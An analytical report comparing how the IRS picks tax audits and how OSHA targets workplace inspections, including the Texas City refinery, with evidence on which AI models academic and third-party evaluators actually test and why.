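The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns, in addition to those it suspects, to help it measure evasion and choose future targets. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 105,167 of these random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, compared with less than 1% for the top 0.01%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the richest Americans were the most honest about their income and that auditing more of them would have been a poor use of money.

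But other evidence shows that the auditors missed a great deal. Between 2009 and 2012, special enforcement programmes led many people, a disproportionate number of them very rich, to disclose hidden foreign accounts. When the random audits included someone with such an account, the auditors rarely detected it.

When auditors examined the owner of a private business, they also usually did not check whether the business had reported its income correctly, so up to half of the taxable income at the very top went largely unexamined. In a smaller programme, auditors examined a random sample of one type of private company directly and found that these companies had failed to report about 20% of their net income. With corrections for both problems, the top 1% accounted for between 20% and 44% of all unreported income, compared with 11% in the random audits. The range is wide because the researchers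 had to make assumptions about how much evasion had gone undetected.

They explain the pattern with a simple model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, such as a lawyer's fee for setting up a shell company, to make evasion harder to detect. The cost is worth paying only for someone who hides a lot of income and is fairly likely to be audited, and both conditions are more common among the rich. In terms of the inspection game, a high audit probability p gives rich taxpayers a reason to reduce the detection probability d.

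Random selection therefore corrects for bias in who gets audited, but not for problems the audit misses. If an evaluator picked AI models at random and gave each the same standard questions, it could badly underestimate the risk from developers with the means to hide problems. It would then have seemingly high-quality evidence for leaving those developers alone.

### What the selection rule aims at

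An agency that uses a statistical model to choose audits also has to decide what the model should predict. Suppose the IRS can audit one of two returns. The first has a 90% chance of containing a $4,000 error and costs $750 to audit. The second has a 40% chance of containing a $100,000 error and costs $15,000 to audit. The IRS will choose the first if the model predicts the chance of an error, and the second if it predicts how much money the audit will bring in, which is $40,000 on average for the second return and $3,600 for the first. But the first audit brings in more per dollar spent, $4.80 compared with $2.67.

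According to IRS officials, the agency responded to the cuts by choosing the returns that an audit was most likely to change. This favours the first kind of return. Fewer audits find nothing, which makes the agency look efficient and spares honest taxpayers an audit, but it also draws auditors towards small, common errors.

The choice of whom to audit can have unintended consequences. Tax Policy Center's *How do IRS audits affect low-income families?* (2024) summarises research by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, who estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as others, although the agency doesn't collect data on race. Most of the disparity came from differences in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the credit. The researchers found that the disparity would narrow if the IRS focused more on how much tax people owed, and less on avoiding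 audits that find nothing and on catching false claims for refunds.

The IRS gives several reasons for auditing so many credit claims. Federal law requires agencies to report improper payments, meaning those that should not have been made or were for the wrong amount, and the credit has a high rate of them. The IRS estimated that 23.5% of what it paid out through the credit in fiscal year 2020, or $16 billion, was improper. Congress has pressed the IRS for decades to reduce these errors. Auditing a claim before paying the refund also means that the IRS doesn't have to recover the money later. The IRS also says that it needs to audit some people at every income level to encourage everyone to comply, and that postal audits are the most efficient use of its limited staff.

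These arguments justify some audits of the credit, but it is less clear that they justify so many. GAO estimates that misreporting of the credit accounts for 6% of all unpaid federal tax. Bloomquist found that, among people with incomes below $50,000, the IRS audited those who claimed the credit four times as often as those who did not between 2010 and 2015. Yet when audits found errors, they led to $500 to $2,000 more in additional tax from people who had not claimed the credit. Bloomquist left out audits that found nothing, which may have been more common among those people. Still, the cost of an audit probably varies much less between two people with similar low incomes than between a worker and a partnership. The pressure to reduce improper payments therefore explains the gap in audit rates better than cost does.

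### When the budget rose and fell again

A law of August 2022 gave the IRS an extra $79.4 billion over several years, including $45.6 billion for enforcement. According to Taxgirl (2026), the number of examination and collection staff rose from about 20,100 to 27,200 during fiscal year 2024. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from roughly 35,000 to 58,000 in the same year, while audits of everyone else fell, so the IRS clearly didn't use the extra staff to send out more letters about the credit. This shift was a deliberate policy and doesn't prove that other agencies would make the same choice with more money.

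Congress then took back $41.8 billion of the enforcement money, and staff left during the federal job cuts of 2025. By January 2026, the IRS had 17,517 examination and collection staff, fewer than before the new funding. CFO Brew reports that revenue from audits fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025, and that the IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals. The total number of audits it closed fell only slightly, from about 506,000 to 498,000, but many of those closed in 2025 had begun earlier.

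For tax year 2021, the latest with complete audit rates, the IRS audited 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those with $5 million to $10 million, and 0.9% of those with $1 million to $5 million. The first two rates are well above the incomplete figures for 2019, but all three are far below those for 2010. For partnerships with at least $10 million in assets, a broader group than the one GAO studied, the rate fell from 2.7% for 2011 to less than 0.1% for 2023. With the original funding, the IRS had expected to raise it to 1% for 2026. The IRS unit for partnerships and similar businesses has since lost more than a fifth of its staff.

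### How far cost explains the choices

Cost explains much of the decline in complex audits, but the IRS still audited more of the richest people when it was told to. In 2020, the Treasury told it to audit 8% of people with incomes of $10 million or more. The audit rate for this group rose from 6.2% for tax year 2017 to 9.2% for 2018, although the IRS had fewer revenue agents than in 2017. Over the same two tax years, the rate for people with incomes of $5 million to $10 million fell from 3.4% to 2.2%. The Treasury's rule may therefore have shifted the neglect to people who were almost as rich, because the extra audits took up agents' time.

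The IRS could probably also have raised more money without retraining any tax examiners. Between 2008 and 2016, it did 30,000 to 50,000 in-person audits a year of people who claimed the credit. Boning and colleagues found that the average in-person audit in the bottom half of the income distribution initially raised less than it cost. The staff who did these audits already had some accounting training, and at least some of them could have audited people with higher incomes. The IRS did not move them, partly because its guidelines told auditors to keep a balanced mix of cases, using criteria other than revenue.

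The record therefore supports the second premise only in part. When money was short, the IRS gave up expensive audits faster than cheap ones, mainly because it no longer had the staff to do them, but it spent additional money on expensive audits when it had some. The cheap postal audits were productive by the agency's own measure, so the IRS didn't choose them simply to inflate the number of audits. But that measure counts an unanswered letter as proof of an error, and the random audits that might have corrected it missed much of the evasion by people with the highest incomes, so the IRS may have audited the wrong people even if it made reasonable use of the evidence it had.

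## How workplace safety regulators choose sites, and what inspections achieve

Workplace safety regulators have better evidence than the IRS about whether they choose the right targets. Employers must record injuries whether or not an inspector visits, and injured workers claim compensation, so researchers can compare injuries at inspected and uninspected workplaces.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in more than half the states and oversees state agencies that do so in the rest. OSHA has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. OSHA and the state agencies can visit less than 1% of them.

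### Who gets an inspection

JD Supra's *OSHA Updates Its Field Operations Manual* gives OSHA's order of priority for inspections. Imminent dangers come first, then deaths and catastrophes, then complaints and referrals. Programmed inspections, which OSHA plans itself, come last. Many belong to an "emphasis programme" for a particular hazard or industry, such as falls or logging.

Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told a congressional subcommittee that state and federal inspectors made about 100,000 visits a year, and that about half followed complaints or accidents. Local offices have little freedom to ignore an accident or a complaint, so the premise that inspectors prefer sites that are cheap to inspect can apply only to the other half. Complaints give the regulator information at almost no cost, but they depend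 on workers noticing a danger and being willing to report it.

The best-studied programme of planned inspections is Site-Specific Targeting, which OSHA ran from 1999 to 2014. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year, all in hazardous industries and with at least 40 employees. The agency put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces, counting only injuries that kept someone away from work or from their normal duties.

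Most local OSHA offices had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on their list. These offices entered the number they expected to inspect, and OSHA's software picked that many at random. Employers didn't know they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Researchers later treated the random selection as an experiment.

### Random inspections in California

When regulators don't choose sites at random, comparing injury rates can make inspections look useless or more effective than they are. Inspectors often go where accidents have happened, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injury rates also usually fall after a bad year, even without an inspection, so a regulator that visits in a bad year may take credit for an improvement it didn't cause.

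California's state agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In the study behind Levine's testimony, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones, each matched to an inspected workplace by industry, region and approximate number of employees. All belonged to single-site firms.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and make the employer fill them in, which can make it look as if the inspection caused injuries. Levine gives the example of very large manufacturing plants, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

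Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the others. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, which we converted from logarithms, run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the uninspected ones. The estimated effect on employment was a 2.7% rise, with a confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the confidence interval runs from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

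Levine estimated that each inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, assuming that all these costs fell by 26%. If the costs fell only as much as the number of injuries did, the saving would be a little over $80,000.

Although the inspections were random, the study was not quite a randomised experiment. In a review published under the study's title, the Department of Labor points out that the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw. They had to choose the comparison group themselves, and it may have included workplaces that the agency picked but its inspectors skipped. The department rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

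### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

The 2023 study of Site-Specific Targeting is larger and has a proper comparison group. It covers 16,141 entries on OSHA's lists from 2001 to 2010, of which the software picked 6,977. In the year of the draw and the four years after it, the workplaces it picked had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) than the workplaces it did not pick.

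That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because by the end of the period inspectors had visited only 78% of the workplaces picked and had also visited 28% of the others, mostly in later years. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They value a serious injury at about $53,500, including medical care and lost wages. An inspection was therefore worth roughly $125,000, or about 35 times what it cost OSHA, though this leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards.

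The estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, emphasises the analysis that the researchers committed to in advance, which showed a 3% reduction in injuries over four years at the workplaces picked for inspection. If inspections had no effect, the probability of a result at least that strong would be 7%. The reduction works out at 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, a third of the later estimate. Even so, an inspection that prevents 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, more than twelve times its cost of $3,400.

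Other studies of the same programme are less encouraging. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effects on injuries or compliance. But its randomised trial included only 2,520 worksites, and a study six times as large only just detected a 3.5% reduction. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and below the cut-off for OSHA's list. They found fewer injuries in the calendar year after inspections but no effect in later years. If the benefit fades that fast, the value of an inspection is well below $125,000.

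Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the threat of an inspection was enough to make workplaces safer. Workplaces just above the cut-off for the primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than those just below. But among workplaces that were not inspected, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below.

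This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the inspection game, in which a higher audit probability deters violations, because employers in the game know the probability and these employers probably did not. OSHA didn't tell them they were on a list, the cut-offs usually changed every year, and OSHA applied them to injury rates from two years earlier. The test is also imprecise, since it can't rule out a threat effect of about 10%, as large as the effect of an actual visit. The finding is better evidence that a regulator gains little from a threat employers don't know about than that employers would ignore one they did know about.

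### The most injuries or the most preventable injuries

OSHA ranked workplaces by their past injury rate. It could instead have ranked them by how many injuries it expected, or by how many it expected an inspection to prevent. The invented example below shows how these three rules can lead to different choices.

| | Foundry | Warehouse | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
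| Injuries per 100 workers | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Injuries a year | 9 | 50 | 60 |
| Reduction after an inspection | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Injuries averted a year | 0.9 | 5 | 1.2 |

Suppose that, of three workplaces, a foundry has the highest injury rate and a factory has the most injuries. The inspector should still visit the third, a warehouse, perhaps because the factory's managers have already fixed everything an inspector would notice.

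Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate what different rules for choosing workplaces would have achieved with the same number of inspections. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. The figure was 2.2 times for choosing workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries, and 1.9 times for choosing those with the most injuries over the previous four years. The best of these rules would have been worth up to $850 million over ten years.

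The simpler rules probably did so well because inspections reduce injuries by roughly similar percentages at many workplaces. If every inspection prevented a tenth of a workplace's injuries, inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries would prevent the most.

Injuries are also much easier to predict than the reductions that inspections achieve. Johnson and colleagues could check their predictions of injuries against what happened, and the predictions explained about 70% of the variation. They couldn't check predicted reductions this way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. In a test on the lists from 2007 to 2010, inspections prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at each of the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 at each of those with the largest predicted reductions, although the difference could be chance.

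Conversable Economist suggests that four years of records work better than one because a single bad year is often bad luck. Another likely reason is that OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, which can rank a foundry above a warehouse that has more injuries in total.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, says that OSHA could have prevented twice as many injuries on the same budget by inspecting different workplaces. This assumes that those workplaces would take no longer to inspect. They would probably be larger, and if each inspection took twice as long, the gain would disappear.

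Despite its low cost and good results, the Site-Specific Targeting programme dwindled from 18 inspections in fiscal year 2016 to one in 2017 and none in 2018, according to OSHA's own records.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines, examined OSHA's role as well as BP's.

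OSHA has had rules on process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions of dangerous chemicals) since 1992. It planned to enforce them through comprehensive inspections, with a highly trained team spending weeks or months at each site. Between 1995 and 2005, it carried out nine of these inspections in the industries it was targeting, none of them at a refinery. State agencies carried out another 48, including six at refineries. Together, they inspected about one in 500 high-hazard sites each year. In the UK, which has a much smaller chemical industry, inspectors visited every such site once every five years.

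The board suspected that OSHA had too few qualified inspectors, but it also blamed the way OSHA chose its targets. OSHA focused on workplaces with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to rare catastrophes. A refinery can have few injuries for years before it explodes. BP's executives also relied too much on injury statistics, and they worked to prevent slips, falls and vehicle accidents while process safety got worse.

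OSHA would have the same problem if it ranked workplaces by number of injuries. An accident that happens once in decades hardly affects four years of records, and an algorithm trained on ordinary injuries can learn little about such accidents. The rules that did well in the study of Site-Specific Targeting are therefore a poor guide to which refineries need inspecting.

A comprehensive inspection might not have prevented the explosion. The board found that the accident probably wouldn't have happened if BP had followed the existing rules, but BP already knew about many of the problems. Its own audits and studies had warned of them since 2002, and the refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". An inspector could have put legal pressure on the company but might not have told it much that was new.

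That pressure had been weak. In the twenty years before the explosion, ten workers died at the refinery, and OSHA proposed fines totalling $270,255 and collected $77,860. In the inspection game, penalties that small may not deter a violation even if an inspection is certain. BP had also ordered its refineries to cut their fixed spending by 25%. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million after the explosion, but that fine couldn't have influenced BP's earlier decisions if the company had no reason to expect it.

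OSHA had also made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. A required study of the refinery's pressure-relief system was 13 years overdue by 2005, so it must have been about six years overdue at the time. The inspectors either missed this or didn't get it fixed. We look at Texas City only because it exploded, and many other refineries went just as long without a comprehensive inspection without exploding.

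### What refinery inspections cost and found

In June 2007, OSHA began a programme to inspect refineries. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015), federal inspectors visited 61 of them by the end of 2013. They issued 1,288 citations and proposed more than $9.3 million in penalties. The most common problems included poorly maintained equipment, missing safety information and inadequate operating procedures.

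Each refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours, forty times as long as an average inspection, according to OSHA slides published by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2012). The extra depth seems to have uncovered more violations. OSHA reports 11.2 citations and $76,800 in penalties per refinery inspection, compared with 2.3 citations and $2,950 for its process safety inspections before 2007. Accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73% of those earlier inspections, and such inspections tend to be shorter and narrower.

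For each hour of work, however, the refinery inspections found far fewer violations than ordinary inspections did. Oil & Gas Journal's *ASSE* gives an average of about three violations per inspection across all industries. In the time one refinery inspection takes, OSHA could do forty ordinary inspections and find about 120 violations. An office that wanted to report as many violations as possible would therefore avoid refineries.

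We can estimate how many accidents the programme had to prevent to be the best use of the time, although we can't tell from citations how many it did prevent. The programme used 1,000 hours for each of the 61 refineries, enough in total for 2,440 ordinary inspections. If those were as effective as inspections under Site-Specific Targeting, they would have prevented about 5,900 serious injuries, or about 2,000 by the more cautious estimate. At $53,500 per injury, preventing them would have been worth roughly $310 million, or $100 million by the cautious estimate.

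If we value each death at $10 million, the harm at Texas City comes to about $160 million, not counting property damage. To match the ordinary inspections, the programme needed to prevent two disasters of that size by the higher estimate, or less than one by the lower. The true requirement is probably lower still, since ordinary workplaces have fewer injuries to prevent than those on OSHA's lists, and refinery inspections also prevent smaller accidents. OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) notes that over the previous fifteen years refineries had had more fatal or catastrophic chemical releases than any other industry under the process safety rules.

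The refinery programme may well have been worth its cost, but OSHA's earlier neglect of refineries wasn't obviously a mistake given the evidence it had. Both judgements depend on how much each inspection reduces the chance of a disaster, and 61 refineries are far too few to measure that.

OSHA later chose to cover more sites in less depth. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019) describes a 2017 programme that covers every site under the process safety rules, including refineries. Inspectors work through a changing list of questions instead of the comprehensive inspection OSHA originally designed. OSHA also trained 411 of its staff in process safety, and team leaders must have taken part in at least six earlier inspections. The board accepted this as an alternative to its recommendation.

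### Credit for longer inspections

For many years, OSHA measured its enforcement mainly by the number of inspections it completed. In *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, a memo to the agency's regional administrators, Kapust (2019) admits that this created "an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". The memo gives no figures for the size of the problem, but an agency has little reason to invent a fault in its own management. The memo is the most direct support in OSHA's records for the premise that evaluators favour targets that take less work to evaluate.

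In October 2015, OSHA began to give longer inspections more credit. It measured this in enforcement units, with an ordinary inspection worth one. OSHA (2019) gives the formula for each type of inspection:

units = ½ × (average days open ÷ 36 + average hours of work ÷ 27.8)

Inspections stayed open for an average of 36 days and took an average of 27.8 hours, so a type of inspection that stayed open for 72 days and took 83.4 hours would earn 2.5 units. Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Implements New System for Measuring Enforcement Activity* reports that a process safety inspection earned seven units, while a complaint that OSHA handled without a visit could earn a ninth of a unit.

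The next three years show no shift towards demanding work.

| Fiscal year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspections | 32,005 | 32,396 | 32,023 |
| Share earning extra credit | 13.8% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Process safety inspections | 238 | 137 | 231 |
| Significant cases | 161 | 76 | 81 |
| Inspections with personal sampling, such as for air contaminants or noise | 1,822 | 1,678 | 1,473 |

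These figures begin after the change, so they can't show any immediate effect. Mondaq's *OSHA To Move To Inspection Weighting System* reports 36,163 inspections for fiscal year 2014. A shift to longer inspections could explain the drop of more than 4,000 by 2016, but so could a loss of staff.

The extra credit was also too small for the largest jobs, so a manager who cared only about units would still avoid refineries. A 1,000-hour inspection, as long as those in the refinery programme, would earn seven units, while 36 average inspections would take the same time and earn 36 units.

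From October 2019, OSHA based the credit on an inspection's expected impact as well as the effort it required. It calculated a base weight from the old formula and multiplied it by a factor that reflected the agency's priorities.

| Type of inspection | Base weight | Units earned | Units per unit of base weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and other significant cases | 5.5 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Deaths, catastrophes and process safety | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
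| Planned inspections for falls, electrical hazards and other leading causes of death | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Planned inspections for other priority hazards, such as heat and combustible dust | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| All others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Quick inspections for falls and similar hazards now earn the most credit for the effort they take. This may be sensible, since these hazards kill many workers and an inspector can cover many sites in a short time. But OSHA describes the factors that set this credit as qualitative and doesn't derive them from estimates of how many deaths each type of inspection prevents.

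The new system also made OSHA's work look more demanding without any change in the inspections. When OSHA applied the system to its 2018 records, the share of inspections earning extra credit rose from 11.8% to 45.8%.

OSHA cut the credit for a process safety inspection from seven units to five. The base weight of 2.5 is an average for a group that also includes inspections after deaths, which are about four times as common and probably much shorter. If a process safety inspection still takes as much effort as its original seven units implied, it now earns 0.7 units per unit of effort, less than an ordinary inspection. The weights were meant to remove the incentive to favor quicker inspections, and OSHA would then have restored that incentive for chemical plants and refineries.

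## Which AI systems are evaluated in practice

Evidence on whether evaluators favour AI systems that are cheap to evaluate comes from research papers, the documents developers release with their models, and government institutes' accounts of their own work. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the figures that the IRS and OSHA publish on their audits and inspections, which let outsiders see whom those agencies did not examine.

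Cost alone does not explain which AI systems are evaluated. Academic research somewhat favors small models, which are less expensive to test than large ones, but it does not similarly favor open-weight models over closed ones. Outside academia, the released models that evaluators overlook tend to be obscure, regardless of what they cost to test.

### What academic researchers use

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They had a language model list every AI model each paper used, then checked 100 papers by hand and found that about 95% of the entries were correct.

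Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. Both shares were higher at the field's three main conferences, and at least a quarter of the papers there must have used both kinds. Price doesn't clearly determine which closed model researchers pick, since Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in 740 papers and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in 670.

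Size makes much more difference. The median open-weight model in these papers has 8 billion parameters, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44% of mentions where the size is known. Models with 7 billion parameters appear in 12,198 papers, while models with 70 billion appear in 4,605. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026, is 350 times the size of the median model.

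Dong and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how evenly the use of each kind of model is spread across institutions. The index is zero if every institution accounts for the same amount of use and close to one if a single institution accounts for nearly all of it. In 2026, it was 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and for open-weight models with up to 10 billion parameters. These lower values are still high, but the index was already about 0.81 for the simpler language models that researchers used before ChatGPT.

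Closed models have spread through universities about as widely as small open ones, likely because researchers can query them through an API without owning any hardware. A comparison between countries supports this explanation, as the use of closed models had the weakest link with GDP per person. By contrast, when a country's share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher, its GDP per person was 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year.

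The systems that academic groups can't evaluate are often large open-weight models, which they would have to run themselves. Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because companies also sell API access to many of these models. Large models may also be at an earlier stage, since every kind of language model started with a few institutions and then spread to others. This includes closed models, whose index was 0.98 in 2021.

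*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects. From 21 million scientific articles, Dunivin identified 157,446 that used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026, and trained a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. The study groups models into families, such as GPT or Qwen. In 2026, the family was open-weight in 44.0% of papers that used only one, and 87.2% of papers that used several included at least one open-weight family.

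Dunivin treats the use of several model families as a rough sign that a paper studies AI itself, so papers that use several are the closest to evaluations. GPT models appeared in 64.6% of them in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen in 62.1%, Meta's Llama in 41.3%, Google's Gemini in 32.9% and Anthropic's Claude in 24.4%. Researchers who compare models do include the leading closed ones, although they test Claude less often than Llama. The study may slightly overstate the use of open-weight models because it classifies whole families rather than individual models. Dong and colleagues, for example, found 566 papers that used closed models from Alibaba.

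Researchers' choices also depend on where they work. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin found that 37.1% of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Anyone can download Qwen for free, so a preference for cheap models would not explain such a large gap. Language and the services available in each country probably matter too.

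### Using a model is not auditing it

Neither study counts audits. Dong and colleagues would count a paper that used GPT-4 to sort news articles by topic in the same way as a study of GPT-4's biases, although the researcher sorting articles may learn nothing about whether the model is safe. By their method, their own paper would count as one that uses an open-weight model, because they extracted their data with Google's Gemma.

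Researchers also learn less from a closed model when they do test it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of model can support. A closed model is enough to prove that something is possible, such as a language model solving a certain kind of problem. It is sufficient "only in principle" for evaluating how a model generally behaves, because the company can change it. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal mechanisms.

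Results about closed models also go out of date when developers retire the models. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of the papers using closed models relied on at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and a third relied on one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of model mentions named an exact version. An evaluation that takes a year to write and publish may describe a model that is no longer available.

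Academic researchers study closed models broadly, but their deepest work has to use open models, which are mostly small. Much of what outsiders know about the inner workings of language models may come from systems far smaller than the ones most people use, and nobody knows how much of it applies to the larger ones.

### Tests that evaluators dropped because of cost

Researchers seldom mention the models they decided not to test, so it is hard to find cases where they excluded one because of cost. Two benchmark papers do explain such a decision.

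Kapoor and colleagues chose not to run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, the most expensive of the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated that the run would cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project, and tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. This is what the neglect argument predicts, though on a small scale, because they ran Opus on the other eight benchmarks.

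Testing Sonnet instead of Opus made little difference to people choosing a product. Few buyers would have picked Opus, because it offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of those eight benchmarks. Someone testing for dangerous abilities couldn't substitute Sonnet, because its results don't show what Opus can do.

OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues free credits for testing its models. Developers can lower the cost of evaluating their own systems this way, and a group with little money might choose which company's models to test based on such credits. An evaluator that accepts them also depends on the company for part of its budget.

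The other example, *CFAgentBench*, is weaker than it first appears. Its public leaderboard includes only open-weight models, and the paper gives the price gap as the "concrete reason". But testing the most expensive closed model would have cost only about $57, which is hardly a serious obstacle even if the leaderboard needs a new run for every major release. A few pages later, the paper describes a run of a leading closed model as cheap and promises to include such models in the next version.

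Even small costs may affect which systems are evaluated when a project has no budget for them or nobody requests one. The omission matters because, by the paper's own account, its finding that agents often fail to repeat their successes has been shown only for models below the frontier. The leaderboard also lacks two low-cost open-weight models, one from Meta and one from DeepSeek, because the service that ran them couldn't handle the benchmark's tools.

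### Well-known models get the most attention

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against a general preference for systems that are cheap to evaluate. They collected the reports that developers published with 186 model releases, 131 open-weight and 55 closed. They then searched for later evaluations and found 248 sources, mostly peer-reviewed papers and third-party leaderboards. For each one, they recorded which of seven social impacts it covered, including bias, privacy and environmental effects, and scored the detail of the reporting from 0 to 3.

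Third parties evaluated American models most often, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to popularity and warn that less prominent models receive little scrutiny. The table compares seven developers more directly by adding up the third-party results that Reuel and colleagues list for each.

| Developer | Open-weight releases | Closed releases | Third-party results | Results per release |
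|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 | 9 | 242 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0 | 216 | 22 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 9 | 184 | 20 |
| BigScience | 3 | 0 | 76 | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 | 66 | 13 |
| Ai2 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| iFLYTEK | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Anthropic's closed models received about as many results per release as Alibaba's open ones. Ai2, an American non-profit, also publishes its models' weights, so evaluators could have tested them without permission. Yet they produced only two results per release, almost as few as for the closed models of the Chinese company iFLYTEK. Ai2 should be near the top of the table if low cost and easy access mattered most.

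These counts are rough. One evaluation can produce several results if it covers several versions of a model or several topics, which raises the counts for developers like Alibaba that release many sizes at once. Reuel and colleagues also had no reliable figures on how many people use closed models, so they inferred the role of popularity without measuring it. They found models partly through leaderboards and existing lists, so the most obscure ones are probably missing from the data. Including them would most likely widen the gap.

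Reuel and colleagues checked whether openness affected how detailed the reporting was, but not whether it affected the number of evaluations. The only clear difference was for financial costs, where open-weight models had about twice the odds of a higher score (95% credible interval 1.2 to 3.3). There was probably a similar difference for environmental costs. For bias, sensitive content, unequal performance and privacy, the results are compatible with no difference.

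Third-party evaluators most often studied the questions that were easiest to study. Of 2,719 third-party results, 1,388 concerned sensitive content such as hate speech, which an evaluator can study by sending prompts and scoring the replies. Only 154 concerned environmental costs, and none concerned the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators, which outsiders can't observe by querying a model.

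None of Anthropic's 184 third-party results covered environmental costs. To assess these, an outsider would need to know how much electricity its models use in data centres that only the company and its suppliers can measure. DeepSeek had no such results either, although its weights are public, so closed weights aren't the only possible reason for the gap. A model can appear on many lists of evaluated systems even if evaluators avoid the questions about it that are hardest to answer.

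### Outside tests in developers' own reports

When a company releases a leading model, it often publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that carried it out. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by other organisations, or roughly two per card.

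The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' model cards, and some receive money from the companies whose models they help to test. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of these private groups, and note that such groups often concentrate on particular risks. They work on some of the most expensive systems in the world to evaluate, so the premise that auditors choose cheaper systems describes them poorly.

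Funding partly explains which systems are evaluated. The mapping shows that evaluators' funding comes disproportionately from a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. A funder that worries about AI-assisted bioterrorism has little reason to pay for tests of weak models, even if it could afford many of them. Developers also invite evaluators to test their models and may provide the computing, which removes some of the cost. An evaluator may have a fixed budget, but it isn't choosing freely among all models.

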